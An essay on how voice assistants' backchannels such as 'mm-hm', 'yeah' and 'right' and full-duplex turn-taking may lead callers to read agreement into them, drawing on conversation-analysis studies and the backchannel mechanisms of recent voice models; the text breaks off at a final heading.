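# How voice agents' backchannels and turn-taking affect user deference and apparent agreement

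## Turn-taking between people and with voice assistants

Turn-taking is how people in a conversation settle who speaks when. While one person talks, the others mostly listen and give short signals such as "mm-hm", "yeah" or a nod, which linguists call backchannels. For years voice assistants could not produce backchannels, because the software had to wait for the user to finish before it made a sound. Assistants on the market in 2026 can produce them while the user is talking, which raises the question of what people take a machine's "mm-hm" to mean and whether it changes what they do next.

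Suppose a woman phones her bank and a voice assistant answers. She explains that she wants to cash in a savings bond before it matures, use the money to clear her car loan, and buy a new bond in the spring, when she expects better rates. The assistant says "mm-hm" after each part of the plan. She concludes that it approves and tells it to go ahead. But each "mm-hm" only signalled that she could keep talking, and the assistant has not compared the penalty for early withdrawal with the interest on the loan.

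Her conclusion is not a silly one. How people organise talk among themselves goes some way to explaining it.

### How people share the floor

A turn is one speaker's stretch of talk, and whoever has the right to talk at a given moment has the floor. When two people talk at once, their speech overlaps. The classic account of turn-taking is *A Simplest Systematics for the Organization of Turn-Taking for Conversation* (1974), which the sociologists Sacks, Schegloff and Jefferson based on tape recordings of natural conversations. Nobody fixes the order and length of turns beforehand in conversation, as the rules do in a debate, yet overwhelmingly one person talks at a time. Overlaps are common but brief, and most changes of speaker happen with little or no gap.

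To explain this, Sacks and colleagues start from the units out of which people build turns: a sentence, a clause, a phrase, sometimes a single word. While a unit is still under way, a listener can usually tell roughly what it will take to finish it. The evidence is in the timing. People begin their replies right at the end of one-word turns, without waiting to find out whether a longer sentence is coming. The point where a unit could be complete is a "transition-relevance place", meaning a place where the speaker may change. When talk reaches the first such place, three rules apply in order:

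1. If the current speaker has picked out the next one, for instance by asking somebody a question, that person has both the right and the duty to speak.
2. If not, anyone may start, and whoever starts first gets the turn.
3. If nobody starts, the current speaker may carry on, and the same rules apply again at the end of the next unit.

The rules also account for most overlap. Since the first person to start gets the turn, two people may both try to start as early as possible and end up speaking at once. A speaker may also stretch the last word, or add "dear" or "please", when the reply has already begun. These overlaps are short because they happen where one of the two speakers should be stopping anyway.

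The third rule lets a person hold the floor for many units in a row, as the bank customer does. Goodwin (1986), in *Between and Within Alternative Sequential Treatments of Continuers and Assessments*, examined one such extended turn, in which a woman named Hyla talks at length while her listener, Nancy, says "uh huh" and later "oh wow". Hyla keeps the turn even though Nancy also speaks. Responses like Nancy's are called backchannels, a term that goes back to the linguist Victor Yngve. In *On getting a word in edgewise* (1970), Yngve pointed out that both parties to a conversation speak and listen at the same time. The person with the turn receives short messages such as "yes" and "uh-huh" over what Yngve called the back channel, without giving up the turn.

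Sacks and colleagues also observed that the person who spoke just before the current speaker tends to speak next, which lets the two check, turn by turn, on hearing, understanding and agreement. People prefer to raise a problem with a turn directly after it. In the bank call, the caller heard "mm-hm" at that point three times, which gives her some reason to infer that the listener had no objection. This reason is weak even between people, since a polite listener may say "mm-hm" and save the objection for the end. It is weaker still with a machine, because the inference assumes that the listener would have objected if there were something to object to.

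### From waiting for silence to listening while speaking

The idea of using backchannels in a spoken interface predates today's assistants. In *Employing Voice Back Channels to Facilitate Audio Document Retrieval*, Schmandt (1988), of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described a system that played recorded or synthetic speech and used the listener's backchannels, such as "mm-hm", to control the flow. It classified these sounds by their length, rhythm and melody, without recognising any words. Newer assistants produce backchannels themselves while the user speaks.

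OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) uses the company's own products to describe the three designs that led to that point. The original ChatGPT Voice used three models in sequence. One transcribed the user's speech, a large language model wrote a reply to the transcript, and a third model turned the reply into speech. Each step took time, and information could be lost between models. For example, a plain transcript of "I suppose so" doesn't record the doubt in the speaker's voice.

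Advanced Voice Mode, its successor, handled audio in a single model. This made it quicker, but it still worked in discrete turns and relied on silence to detect that the user had finished. Sacks and colleagues found that people hear where a sentence is heading, so they can tell a pause in the middle of a thought from the end of one. A system that relies on silence will sometimes treat a user's hesitation, or a burst of background noise, as the end of the turn and start talking. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks* (2026), an article in the AI newsletter *The Batch*, describes how developers have spent years adjusting for this outside the model, by tuning the length of silence that counted as an ending and padding the timers. These adjustments didn't let the assistant say "mm-hm" in the middle of a user's story, because it could speak only after treating the user's turn as over, when anything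 it said was a turn of its own.

A full-duplex system can listen and speak at the same time. The term comes from telecommunications, where it distinguishes telephones, on which both parties can talk at once, from walkie-talkies, on which they must alternate. In 2024 the French laboratory Kyutai presented Moshi as the first real-time full-duplex spoken language model. Nvidia followed in January 2026 with PersonaPlex, which builds on Moshi and whose weights anyone can download. These models mostly interested researchers and developers, but full-duplex systems reached a mass audience in the summer of 2026.

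### GPT-Live

OpenAI released GPT-Live on 8 July 2026, in a larger version for paying ChatGPT users and a smaller one for everyone else. The model processes incoming audio continuously while it generates its own. Many times a second, it chooses whether to speak, keep listening, pause, interrupt or call a tool. *The Batch* lists backchanneling as a separate action from talking and waiting. OpenAI did not disclose the details of the architecture or the training data at launch, so outsiders cannot see directly what prompts an "mhmm" at a given moment.

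GPT-Live's other new feature is that it can hand tasks to a separate model while it keeps talking with the user. It does this when a question needs a web search, longer reasoning or several tools, and it adds the result to the conversation when it arrives. The second model, which was GPT-5.5 at launch, shares the context of the conversation. In OpenAI's tests, the largest gains came on tasks that the voice model hands over. On BrowseComp, which tests the ability to find obscure facts on the web, GPT-Live-1 at its highest reasoning setting answered 75.2 per cent of questions correctly, against 0.7 per cent for Advanced Voice Mode.

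This division matters a good deal for the bank customer because a backchannel has to come while she is still talking. If a second model is needed to assess her plan, it can start only after the voice model has passed the plan on. An "mhmm" halfway through her explanation will therefore usually come before any assessment of what she is proposing. A human clerk can also murmur "mm-hm" before thinking, but the same clerk then considers the plan and may frown if doubtful.

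According to OpenAI, ChatGPT uses phrases like "mhmm" or "got it" to acknowledge what users say "so you know it's following along". The backchannel is thus meant to inform users about the system's state, but "following along" could mean that the audio is coming through, that the model has parsed the words, or that it has grasped the speaker's point. "Got it" is also much closer than "mhmm" to an outright claim of understanding.

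The evaluations published at launch do not show whether backchannels mislead users about what the system has understood. Human raters held matched conversations of five to ten minutes with GPT-Live-1 and the older Advanced Voice Mode, and preferred the new system 75.7 per cent of the time. They compared the systems overall and on turn-taking, interruptions, flow and naturalness. These measure how pleasant the conversation was, and a rater could enjoy a conversation more because of the "mhmm"s and still come away with a wrong idea of what the system had understood. The safety tests in OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) cover other risks, such as self-harm and emotional reliance.

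OpenAI also says that more than 150 million people a week talk to ChatGPT using features like Voice and Dictation. That figure includes people who only dictate messages and may never hear a backchannel, and OpenAI did not publish a separate number for spoken conversation. It is therefore a better estimate of how many people could easily use GPT-Live than of how many have heard its backchannels. Still, OpenAI made the new models the default for ChatGPT Voice, including for free accounts. Atty Eleti, who leads the product, told Axios, in *OpenAI bets voice will become AI's primary interface with new models*, that voice could in time become "kind of the primary interface to computing".

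### On the telephone, and at other companies

The bank call became possible in practice on 10 September 2026, when OpenAI opened GPT-Live-1 to outside developers through its API, with support for telephone calls. According to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026), a business can connect the voice model to GPT-6 Astra or to another company's model for harder work, and can set the agent's tone, pace and conversational style through written instructions. A firm can therefore influence how warm and encouraging its telephone agent sounds, and a firm that is selling something may have a reason to do so.

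The same announcement reports three findings about how the new design affects conversation. GPT-Live-1 scored 30 percentage points higher than GPT-Realtime-2.1, an earlier OpenAI model for developers, on Full Duplex Bench, which measures how well a model handles pauses, turn changes, interruptions and backchannels. Speak, a language-tutoring company, found that its tutor interrupted learners almost 80 per cent less often than with turn-based systems. Yelp, which uses the model to answer restaurants' telephones, noticed callers beginning to speak in fuller, more natural sentences. Yelp's observation is weak evidence because it comes from a customer testimonial on a product page, but it suggests that people adjust their own speech to the way the machine takes turns.

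Google has put more emphasis on speed. *Google's new speech model Gemini 3.8 Live supports real-time reasoning* (Wheatley, 2026) reported in September that the model could keep talking while it ran tools in the background, and could use early cues such as "let me check that". Its successor, Gemini 4 Live, came out on 2 December 2026 and is available in the Gemini app and Search, among other places (McNeal, 2026, *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Live*). Google's announcement, *Introducing Gemini 4 Live and Gemini 4 Live Translate* (Li and Crew, 2026; reproduced in Releasebot's *Gemini Updates & Release Notes*, 2026), gives the delay before the first sound as 0.39 seconds, down from over a second. When a request takes several steps, the model acknowledges the user at once and does the work in parallel.

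An acknowledgement such as "let me check that" is not a backchannel in Yngve's sense, because the user has finished and the assistant has taken the floor. It also commits the assistant to checking, whereas an "mm-hm" in the middle of the user's sentence commits it to very little, so it is harder to show that the "mm-hm" was misleading. Both can give the impression that the assistant understands. In a testimonial published by Google, Stefan Blos, who works with developers at the video and chat company Stream, said of Gemini 4 Live that "it feels like it truly understands".

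### Five things an "mm-hm" might do

Researchers have never agreed on what to call these signals, and their terms reflect different theories of what the signals mean. *Listener response*, an overview of the field, lists "signals of continued attention", "recognition", "assent terms", "encourager" and "continuers" among the terms that scholars have used since the 1950s for much the same behaviour. Calling the behaviour a signal of attention implies less than calling it recognition, and calling it assent implies more than either. The bank customer treated the assistant's "mm-hm" as assent. Whether she was right, and whether it mattered, depends on several separate questions.

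The least demanding question is whether the system was paying attention, that is, receiving her speech and leaving her the floor. The "mm-hm"s she heard were probably accurate about that. Understanding is more demanding, because the assistant would have to be able to use what she said, for instance by noticing later that the new bond depends on rates in the spring. Agreement is different again, since a listener can understand a plan perfectly and think it a bad one. Even if the assistant thought well of the plan, she would still not have the bank's permission to break the bond early.

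It can also be unclear whether a user has given the assistant permission to act. A customer who murmurs "mm-hm" when the assistant reads out the terms of a withdrawal may be authorising it or only showing that she is listening. In Antigravity, Google's tool for programmers, users can approve routine steps aloud but must click to approve actions with serious effects.

A caller who plans to cash in a bond may believe that the assistant agrees with her and act no differently for it, because she had already made up her mind. She may also go ahead more readily simply because the call went smoothly, without forming any belief about the assistant's opinion. Asking callers afterwards whether they felt understood would not distinguish these cases. A study would need to take callers with similar plans, have the assistant say "mm-hm" while some of them talk and stay silent until the others finish, and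 count how many in each group cash in their bonds.

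## What "mm-hm", "yeah" and "right" mean between people

The bank customer took the assistant's "mm-hm" as assent. Whether she could fairly have taken a human clerk's "mm-hm" the same way depends on how much the clerk committed to by saying it. A listener can convey increasing commitment, from "I can hear you" to "you're right", in roughly this order.

| What the listener conveys | Typical form | What the speaker may fairly count on |
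|---|---|---|
| I hear you | "mm", or any well-timed sound | Her voice is getting through |
| Go on | "mm-hm", "uh-huh" | The listener expects more and is leaving her the floor |
| I understand | "oh", "I see", some uses of "yeah" | The listener claims to have followed her |
| I share your attitude | "oh wow", a nod in the middle of a story | The listener sees the events as she does |
| I accept your claim | "exactly", "that's right", some uses of "right" and "yeah" | The listener would say the same if she asked |

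The order isn't strict. A clerk can accept a caller's arithmetic without sharing her excitement, and can say "go on" without understanding her at all. The forms are only typical examples, because a word like "yeah" can belong on almost any row, depending on what it follows and how it sounds.

### Letting a chance go by

Linguists used to describe "uh huh" as a signal of attention or understanding. Schegloff (1982), in *Discourse as an Interactional Achievement*, objected that a listener who says it is at best claiming to pay attention. Someone reading a newspaper can still say "uh huh" at the right moments. Attention also doesn't explain why people choose "uh huh" in particular, because almost any reply shows that the speaker paid attention to what came before.

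In Schegloff's account, a listener who says only "uh huh" at the end of a sentence or clause passes up a chance to take the turn, and so treats the other person's talk as unfinished. Schegloff calls the sound a continuer in this use. The listener doesn't just claim to understand whether the speaker has finished, but acts on that understanding, so the speaker can see if it is wrong. In a call to a radio phone-in, a man described a judge who was tired of contracts that gave things in big writing and took them away in small writing, and who had declared one void. The host said "mhhm" and waited for more, but the caller had finished, and had to explain that the news might help a woman who had rung the programme earlier.

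After almost anything a person says, the listener can show trouble with hearing or understanding by asking "huh?" or "who?", or by repeating a word. Conversation analysts call this initiating repair. A listener who says "uh huh" instead also passes up this chance, so the speaker reasonably supposes that there was no trouble. Schegloff adds that people often use the same queries to lead up to a disagreement, as in "You paid how much?", so the speaker may also suppose that no disagreement is coming.

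This explains how the bank customer could take "mm-hm" as approval. He could reason that the listener did not query the plan, so he probably understood it, and so probably had no objection. Either inference could be wrong. Schegloff calls "uh huh" "equivocal" as a sign of understanding or agreement, and adds that people who have relied on it "will have discovered and regretted" this.

In one of his recordings, a woman says that a man is going to make his own paintings, and her listener says "mm hmm". She then corrects herself, saying she meant his own frames, and the listener says "yeah". The listener may not have noticed the slip, but Jefferson, in *Preliminary notes on abdicated other-correction*, describes cases in which a listener has the means to recognise a statement as false and accepts it anyway, with an acknowledgement. When the speaker then corrects the statement, the listener gives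 exactly the same response. Jefferson suggests that listeners may do this to play down the mistake.

Saying nothing wouldn't solve the problem. *Third turn repair* notes that speakers may leave an opening for a continuer and can notice when none comes. A silent clerk might leave the caller wondering whether the line had dropped or whether she had said something foolish.

### Ten encouragements and a qualified answer

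Another call to the radio programme shows how little a run of continuers may reveal about the listener's opinion. The caller says she has a question, then describes waving at a taxi from a corner near Queens Boulevard in New York. The taxi drove straight past her. She could have walked to a cab stand three or four blocks further on, but she was already on the corner. While she explains this, the host says "mm hm" eight times and "right?" twice. When she finally asks whether the driver wasn't supposed to stop for her, the host replies, "If he is on duty."

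The host had not hinted at that condition in any of his ten responses, but he was not hiding his opinion. The caller had told him that a question was coming, and he waited for it before giving his answer. If she had hung up just before asking it, she might have believed that he was on her side.

At one point the caller acted out hailing the cab with exaggeration ("Okay, I want you, I want you"), and the host said only "mm hm". She broke off to say that she was waving her arm as she spoke, and then, laughing, that she was doing it in her living room. The host laughed too, and she went back to the taxi story. Schegloff thinks she had wanted a livelier reaction to her performance than "mm hm". So a sound that encourages a speaker at one point in a conversation can seem slightly cold at another.

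Schegloff also suggests that a listener who gives the same response four or five times in a row may seem to be losing interest, and that varying the responses can avoid this impression. A developer might have a voice assistant alternate "mm-hm", "yeah" and "right" just to sound less mechanical, and so make it express agreement where nobody intended it to.

### Reacting to what somebody says

Some short responses react to what was said and don't just signal "go on". When Nancy says "oh wow" in the conversation described earlier, she treats what Hyla has just said as remarkable. Goodwin calls this an assessment, and found that speakers handle assessments and continuers differently. Hyla often begins her next clause before Nancy has finished saying "uh huh", but she waits for Nancy to finish saying "oh wow", sometimes drawing a breath to delay. She waits even when she has suddenly remembered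 something else she wants to say.

Goodwin's explanation is that "uh huh" treats a piece of talk as a step towards more talk, so it can overlap with the next piece without causing problems. "Oh wow" responds to something specific and would be out of place once the story had moved on. If a clerk had said "oh nice" when the caller mentioned clearing her car loan, the clerk would have been responding to the loan, whereas "mm-hm" could have followed almost anything.

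Stivers (2008), in *Stance, Alignment, and Affiliation During Storytelling*, separates two kinds of support a listener can give. Alignment is support for the activity, which the listener gives by accepting that a story is under way and letting the teller keep talking. Affiliation is support for the teller's attitude to the events, which the listener gives by treating them as funny, unfair or sad because the teller does. Stivers studied about 40 videotaped stories told in American English among two to five people, and picked out 40 nods made without words.

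Listeners tended to nod and to say "mm hm" at different points in a story. Katie begins a story by saying that Curt's parents came to dinner, and her guest Taryn says "mm hm". A moment later Katie acts out the offer that she and her housemate made ("Leave your dog, we'll babysit your dog"), which gives Taryn something to have an attitude about, and Taryn nods. According to Stivers, a listener who nods in the middle of a story claims to see things from the teller's side and gives a first endorsement of that view, while one who says "mm hm" makes no claim about the teller's attitude.

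Tellers seem to notice the difference. Nicole, a hair stylist, tells her colleague Shauna that she will take her boyfriend to Stevie's for his birthday, because she has a gift certificate. Shauna says "mm hm". Nicole adds "for my birthday", which contributes very little, and looks at Shauna. Nicole goes on only after Shauna nods. Stivers concludes that the "mm hm" had not been enough. But Nicole had not been looking at Shauna until then, so she may have wanted her colleague's attention as much as her sympathy.

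A listener can say "oh" to show understanding without sharing the speaker's attitude. In one conversation, Lianne explains that a choral fellowship would have required her to live in Los Angeles. Taryn says "oh", which shows that she has learned something but not what she thinks of it. When Lianne says outright that she doesn't want to be in Los Angeles, Taryn nods.

A listener can also endorse too much too early. When Nancy says halfway through the plot of a play that it sounds "so good", Hyla tells her to wait and carries on. At the climax of a story, a nod is no longer enough, and the teller looks for the response the story has been leading up to, such as laughter or outrage. A nod therefore doesn't always mean agreement, and its meaning depends on where in the story it comes.

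This research applies only partly to telephone assistants, because neither party to a call can see a nod. Without nods, callers may pay more attention to how warm an "mm-hm" sounds, but we can't tell from Stivers's recordings, which are all of face-to-face conversations. The distinction still applies to the bank customer. A clerk might share her relief at the thought of being rid of the car loan and still think that cashing in the bond is a poor way to do it.

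### "Yeah", "right" and the sound of agreement

"Yeah" can express agreement, but listeners also commonly use it when they are getting ready to talk. According to *When Phonation Matters*, Jefferson argued in 1984 that "yeah" marks this "imminent speakership", whereas "mm hm" and "uh huh" mark "passive recipiency", meaning that the listener is content to go on listening. A listener who says "yeah" may well be about to disagree.

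Other researchers tested this by counting. Drummond and Hopper examined 750 acknowledgements in telephone calls and found that "yeah" led into a turn about half the time, and "uh huh" and "mm-hm" only 4 to 5 per cent of the time. Zimmerman (1993), in *Acknowledgement tokens and speakership incipiency revisited*, objected that such counts mean little unless each word is first placed in the turn that the two people are building together. Jurafsky, Shriberg and colleagues (1998), in *Lexical, Prosodic, and Syntactic Cues for Dialog Acts*, later used a much larger sample of 205,000 utterances from 1,155 American telephone conversations, which seven graduate students labelled by function. Leaving aside agreements and answers to questions, speakers went on to take the floor after 41 per cent of their "yeah"s and 11 per cent of their "uh-huh"s. Jefferson's contrast holds up, though the gap is smaller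 than in Drummond and Hopper's count. Zimmerman's objection still partly applies, because the team simply counted every case in which the same person went on talking.

The students also labelled agreement separately, so their counts show roughly how often each word expresses it. The table shows how each word's uses were divided among four functions. The transcripts did not distinguish "mm-hm" from "uh-huh".

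| Word on its own | Agreeing | "Go on" | Starting to talk | Answering "yes" | Uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "uh-huh" or "mm-hm" | 3% | 84% | 10% | 3% | 13,950 |
| "yeah" | 20% | 42% | 29% | 10% | 16,634 |
| "right" | 26% | 59% | 15% | very rare | 4,114 |
| "exactly" | 100% | – | – | – | 299 |

"Right" was used more often as a continuer than to express agreement, but it was still about eight times as likely as "uh-huh" to express agreement. "Exactly" was used only to express agreement.

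These figures probably understate agreement. The students labelled written transcripts without hearing the calls, and had instructions to mark doubtful cases as continuers. One of them later rechecked 44 of the conversations with the sound on. She changed 114 of 5,757 labels, 43 of them from continuer to agreement, or a little over 4 per cent of the continuers. If that correction applied evenly, "uh-huh" would still express agreement in less than a tenth of its uses.

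She heard on the recordings how the voice can move a word along the scale. Continuers were generally shorter and quieter than agreements, with a lower and flatter pitch. Some were long and loud, but these ended in a rising pitch that invited the other person to carry on. A high pitch that then fell sounded more like agreement. A "yeah" sounded less like agreement after a long pause, since people tend to delay when they have doubts, and more like agreement when it ran straight into a supporting remark. For example, when one speaker said that people probably didn't realise what was out there, the other replied "Yeah, I'm sure a lot of them are missing those household items" without a break, and the labeller changed that "yeah" from a continuer to an agreement.

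In *When Listeners Talk* (2001), Rod Gardner argues that pitch also affects the meaning of even the smallest of these sounds. He treats "mm hm" and "uh huh" as continuers, and "mm" and "yeah" as acknowledgements, with which the listener claims to have understood or to agree with what the speaker has said. An "mm" that falls in pitch is a weak acknowledgement. If the pitch falls and then rises, "mm" works as a continuer, and if it rises and then falls, "mm" becomes more of a reaction to the content.

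In the bank call, with a human clerk on the line, the choice of word matters when the caller says, "They only keep three months' interest, so I'd still come out ahead." The clerk says "mm-hm", quickly and flatly, over the end of her sentence. She can reasonably infer that he has heard her and expects her to go on. If he tells her two minutes later that the penalty is six months' interest, she may wish he had said so sooner, but he hasn't contradicted himself.

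Suppose he instead says "right", immediately and with a falling pitch. People use that word to confirm things, and the caller has just made a claim about the bank's terms, which he is in a good position to know. She may now fairly infer that the penalty is three months' interest, and if it is six, he has misled her. She still can't infer that he recommends the plan, because he has accepted only a figure and some arithmetic, and she may have reasons for keeping the bond that neither of them has mentioned.

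This effect depends on the timing and intonation of "right" as well as the word itself. If the clerk had said it earlier, after "I've got this savings bond", he could have confirmed only that she had one. If his voice had risen at the end, as the radio host's did, he would have been asking her to continue.

### When the two people have different habits

Most of this evidence comes from analysts who infer how a speaker understood a response from what the speaker did next. This method works best when both people learned the same conventions. Jefferson (2002), in *Is "no" an acknowledgment token?*, found that conventions differ even between native speakers of British and American English. British listeners regularly use "no" as a continuer, meaning "go on", while Americans use it more selectively, to side with the speaker. An American speaker could easily mistake a British listener's continuer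 for sympathy.

Japanese listener responses, called *aizuchi*, include "hai", which dictionaries translate as "yes" but which often means only that the person is listening. *Backchannels across cultures* (White, 1989) compared Americans from the Midwest with people born and raised in Japan, all speaking English, and found that the Japanese listeners gave several types of backchannel far more often. If the American speakers judged these listeners by American standards, they would have thought them more enthusiastic than they were, or perhaps impatient.

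Researchers disagree about how much harm this does. White did not find that such differences led people to think badly of each other. Cutrone (2014), in *A cross-cultural examination of the backchannel behavior of Japanese and Americans*, studied 30 conversations in English between Japanese and American partners and concluded that the differences contributed to negative perceptions. The groups differed in how many backchannels they gave, where they placed them and what they used them for. *A case study examining backchannels in conversations between Japanese–British dyads* reached the same conclusion about negative perceptions, and found that the Japanese participants gave more backchannels at pauses, after the speaker's gestures, and after phrases such as "you know". These studies are about whether people like each other's way of listening, and a person can like how someone listens while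 being wrong about what that listener thinks.

An experiment with Chinese and Canadian participants addresses that question more directly. The researchers videotaped conversations between two Chinese speakers, between two Canadians, and in two kinds of mixed pair, then tested how much the listeners remembered. Listeners who gave more backchannels remembered more when both people came from the same culture, but less in the mixed pairs. A speaker who took more "mm-hm"s and nods as a sign of better recall would therefore have misjudged a listener from the other culture.

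The researchers suggested that the backchannels had acted as misleading feedback. In *Interruption and Involvement*, Li and colleagues (2005) write that people speaking a second language may smile, nod or say "uh" when they haven't understood, to hide their confusion or get over their nerves. If that happened here, the confusion came first and the backchannels covered it up. The nodding may also have encouraged the speakers to hurry on, leaving their listeners further behind. A correlation can't show which explanation is right, and both may be. The experiment measured recall, so it is more direct evidence of a false impression of understanding than of a false impression of agreement.

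The participants may not have noticed anything wrong. In a related study, Canadian and Chinese participants found little difference between their conversations with each other and those within their own group, and reported few difficulties with language or culture.

The anthropologists Daniel Maltz and Ruth Borker proposed in 1982 that American women tend to say "mm-hm" to mean "I'm listening, go on", while American men tend to mean "I agree", or at least "I follow you so far". By their account, a man would therefore hear agreement that a woman never gave, and might later complain that she had changed her mind. A woman would hear too little response from a man and think he wasn't listening.

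The proposal is well known and easy to recognise in anecdotes, but Maltz and Borker based it on their interpretation of other people's research, much of it on how boys and girls play. They did not test how men and women interpret the same "mm-hm". Even a reliable difference in how often the two sexes use the sound would not show that they understand it differently. Jurafsky and colleagues noted in passing that some speakers used one word for "go on" and another for agreement, while others used the same word for both and changed the intonation. A listener may therefore need to know a speaker's own habits as well as those of the speaker's group.

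### How far a plain "mm-hm" is to blame

There is a good case that this worry is misplaced, because adults have a lifetime of practice and know that "mm-hm" promises nothing. In their review of the research, Albert and De Ruiter describe repair as the set of methods people use to detect and deal with trouble in speaking, hearing and understanding. Without these methods, new problems would arise before anybody had cleared up the old ones. The recordings in this section show people using them. Nicole tried to get a better response than "mm hm", Hyla told Nancy to wait, and the man telling the story about the judge saw at once that the host had missed his ending.

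But in each of these cases the speaker wanted a different response and noticed that it hadn't come. A speaker who hopes for approval and mistakenly thinks she has it won't notice anything missing, so she has no reason to ask. Her mistake wouldn't appear in the transcript unless the listener later said something that revealed it, so the recordings can't show that such mistakes are rare. The mixed Chinese and Canadian pairs suggest that people can badly misjudge a listener while the conversation seems to be going well.

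A clerk who says a single flat "mm-hm" in the middle of a caller's explanation should get little of the blame if she concludes that he agrees. "Mm-hm" rarely expresses agreement, so she has added most of that meaning herself. The clerk is more at fault if he says it directly after a claim he knows is false, and even more so if he lets her hang up without correcting it. If he says "right" there instead, promptly and with a falling pitch, he bears most of the responsibility.

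## How a voice model decides when to say "mm-hm"

A clerk who says "mm-hm" at the right moment has normally understood enough of the caller's sentence to know that more is coming. A voice model can get the timing right with less understanding, because developers mostly train it to match the timing of human listeners. Some models learn backchannels as a by-product of training on recorded conversations. Others have a separate mechanism that controls when a backchannel starts, which developers can turn up or down. OpenAI did not say at launch which method produces GPT-Live's "mhmm", but researchers have described both in detail for open models.

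### Learning from recorded conversations

The open models Moshi and PersonaPlex learned to backchannel in the first way. *Multi-Faceted Interactivity Alignment in Full-Duplex Speech Models* (Ohashi, Zeghidour and colleagues, 2026) explains how such models work. The training data are recordings of two people talking, with each voice on its own channel. Software converts the sound into tokens, small units that a model can predict. The model receives one person's channel as if it came from a user and learns to predict the next token on the other channel. While the user is talking, the right prediction is nearly always silence, but occasionally it is the start of a "yeah", because the listener on the recording said "yeah" there.

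The model learns to give backchannels without being told what they are, but it is hard to make it give more of them. Training rewards it for predicting one token at a time, which makes the timing of whole utterances hard to improve. Ohashi and colleagues cite earlier studies in which full-duplex models stayed silent too long, took turns at the wrong moment and gave too few backchannels.

### A separate network for backchannels

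Züfle, Polák and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Backchannels in Streamable Full-Duplex Models*, offer more direct control. They attached a small network, which they call a backchannel head, to PersonaPlex and to a smaller model. Both models work in frames of 0.08 seconds. At each frame t, the model computes a hidden state, hₜ, which is a long list of numbers derived from the conversation so far. The model uses this list to predict what comes next. The head reads the same list and outputs pₜ, the probability that a backchannel should begin in the next frame:

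pₜ = σ(W₂ · GELU(W₁hₜ + b₁) + b₂)

The head learns the weights W₁ and W₂ and the constants b₁ and b₂ during training. It uses W₁ and b₁ to turn the hidden state into a new list of numbers, then applies GELU, a standard function that keeps the large positive numbers and suppresses the negative ones. It uses W₂ and b₂ to combine the results into a single number, which σ converts into a probability between 0 and 1. Züfle and colleagues set b₂ at the start so that the head's initial predictions reflect how common backchannels are. If backchannels begin in 1 per cent of frames, b₂ starts at about −4.6, which σ turns into 0.01.

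If pₜ reaches a threshold, τ, the system forces a special backchannel token into the stream of text that the model produces alongside its speech. The model then picks the word, such as "yeah", "uh-huh" or "right". During training, Züfle and colleagues never rewarded the model for producing the token, so that only the head would start a backchannel.

The table below uses made-up values for the bank customer's explanation. The last two columns show what she would hear with a high threshold and a low one.

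| The caller has just said | pₜ | τ = 0.6 | τ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'd like to cash in" | 0.02 | silence | silence |
| "my savings bond," | 0.35 | silence | backchannel |
| "and they only" | 0.04 | silence | silence |
| "keep three months' interest," | 0.64 | backchannel | backchannel |
| "so I could clear the car loan" | 0.48 | silence | backchannel |
| "and buy a new one in the spring." | 0.71 | backchannel | backchannel |

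She hears two backchannels with the high threshold and four with the low one. The second assistant may well strike her as more interested in her plan, but the only difference between the two is a number that a developer chose. (In practice each backchannel would also shift the later values a little, because the model takes its own speech into account.)

Other developers have made these decisions explicit in different ways. *DuplexSLA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that can label its turn-taking decisions every 0.16 seconds, on a channel separate from its speech. Its "backchannel" label marks a short signal from the user, so that the assistant keeps talking. *AdaptDuplex* (2026) describes a system that lets developers make particular decisions more or less likely while it is running, without retraining it. Explicit decisions make complaints easier to investigate, since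 a company could log each one with its time. With a model that has only learned from recordings, an investigator would have to infer the decision from the audio.

### What the head learns to predict

Züfle and colleagues trained the head on Fisher, a collection of about 2,000 hours of English telephone conversations. They counted only frames in which one person was speaking and the listener, whose part the model was learning, was silent. The correct answer for a frame is 1 if the listener began a backchannel in the next frame, and 0 otherwise.

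Backchannels begin in only about 1 per cent of frames, so a head that always predicted "no" would be right about 99 per cent of the time but would never produce a backchannel. To prevent this, the team used focal loss. A loss is a penalty that training is designed to reduce, and focal loss gives very little weight to easy cases that the head already gets right. The penalty for one frame is −α(1 − p̃)² log p̃, where p̃ is the probability the head assigned to the correct answer. The weight α is 0.9 for frames where a backchannel follows and 0.1 for the rest.

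For example, say the head outputs 0.02 for two frames, and a backchannel follows only the first. With the ordinary penalty, −log p̃, the missed backchannel would be penalized about 190 times as much as the correct "no". But there are about 99 correct "no"s for every backchannel, so their penalties still add up. With focal loss, the missed backchannel is penalized about four million times as much, so the easy frames hardly affect the total.

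The head therefore learns when a human listener would respond. The correct answers don't record whether that listener understood the sentence, believed it or had any reason to believe it. If the bank customer says that the penalty is three months' interest when it is really six, the training doesn't directly teach the head to withhold its "mm-hm". The head could learn to do so indirectly if listeners on the recordings tended to go quiet after false claims, but the Fisher calls were mostly between strangers, who would often have had no way of knowing that a claim was false.

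Some backchannels in the training material were not responses to the sentences they accompanied. To make the model react reliably to the special token, Züfle and colleagues copied in extra backchannels from elsewhere, placing them where the listener had been silent for at least 1.5 seconds and the speaker went on for at least another second.

The head may still respond to content, because it reads the hidden state that the model also uses to compose its replies, and that state may carry a good deal of what the user has said. In *How Should LLMs Listen While Speaking?*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built two versions of a full-duplex system. One mixes the user's audio into the model's own stream of text and speech at every step, as Moshi does, while the other keeps it in a separate memory that the model can consult. The first was consistently better at answering spoken questions, which suggests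 mixing the streams gives the model a better grasp of what the user means.

A head attached to such a model might detect that a clause is complete or that a story has reached its point, and it will use that information as far as it helps predict timing. Knowing whether a plan is sensible would rarely improve that prediction, so even if the model could judge the plan, its judgment is unlikely to affect the "mm-hm".

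Züfle and colleagues also tested how well the hidden states predict human timing. They fed the models conversations in which 574 human backchannels had been silenced, and trained a separate small network to guess from the hidden states where each had begun. With PersonaPlex, the network guessed much better after the team had trained the model together with the head. *F-Actor* (Züfle, Klejch and colleagues, 2026) introduced the smaller model, also called F-Actor, which was designed to follow instructions about how to behave in a conversation. With F-Actor, the guesses improved a lot in the middle layers but only a little in the last layer, which the head reads.

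### How the backchannels sounded

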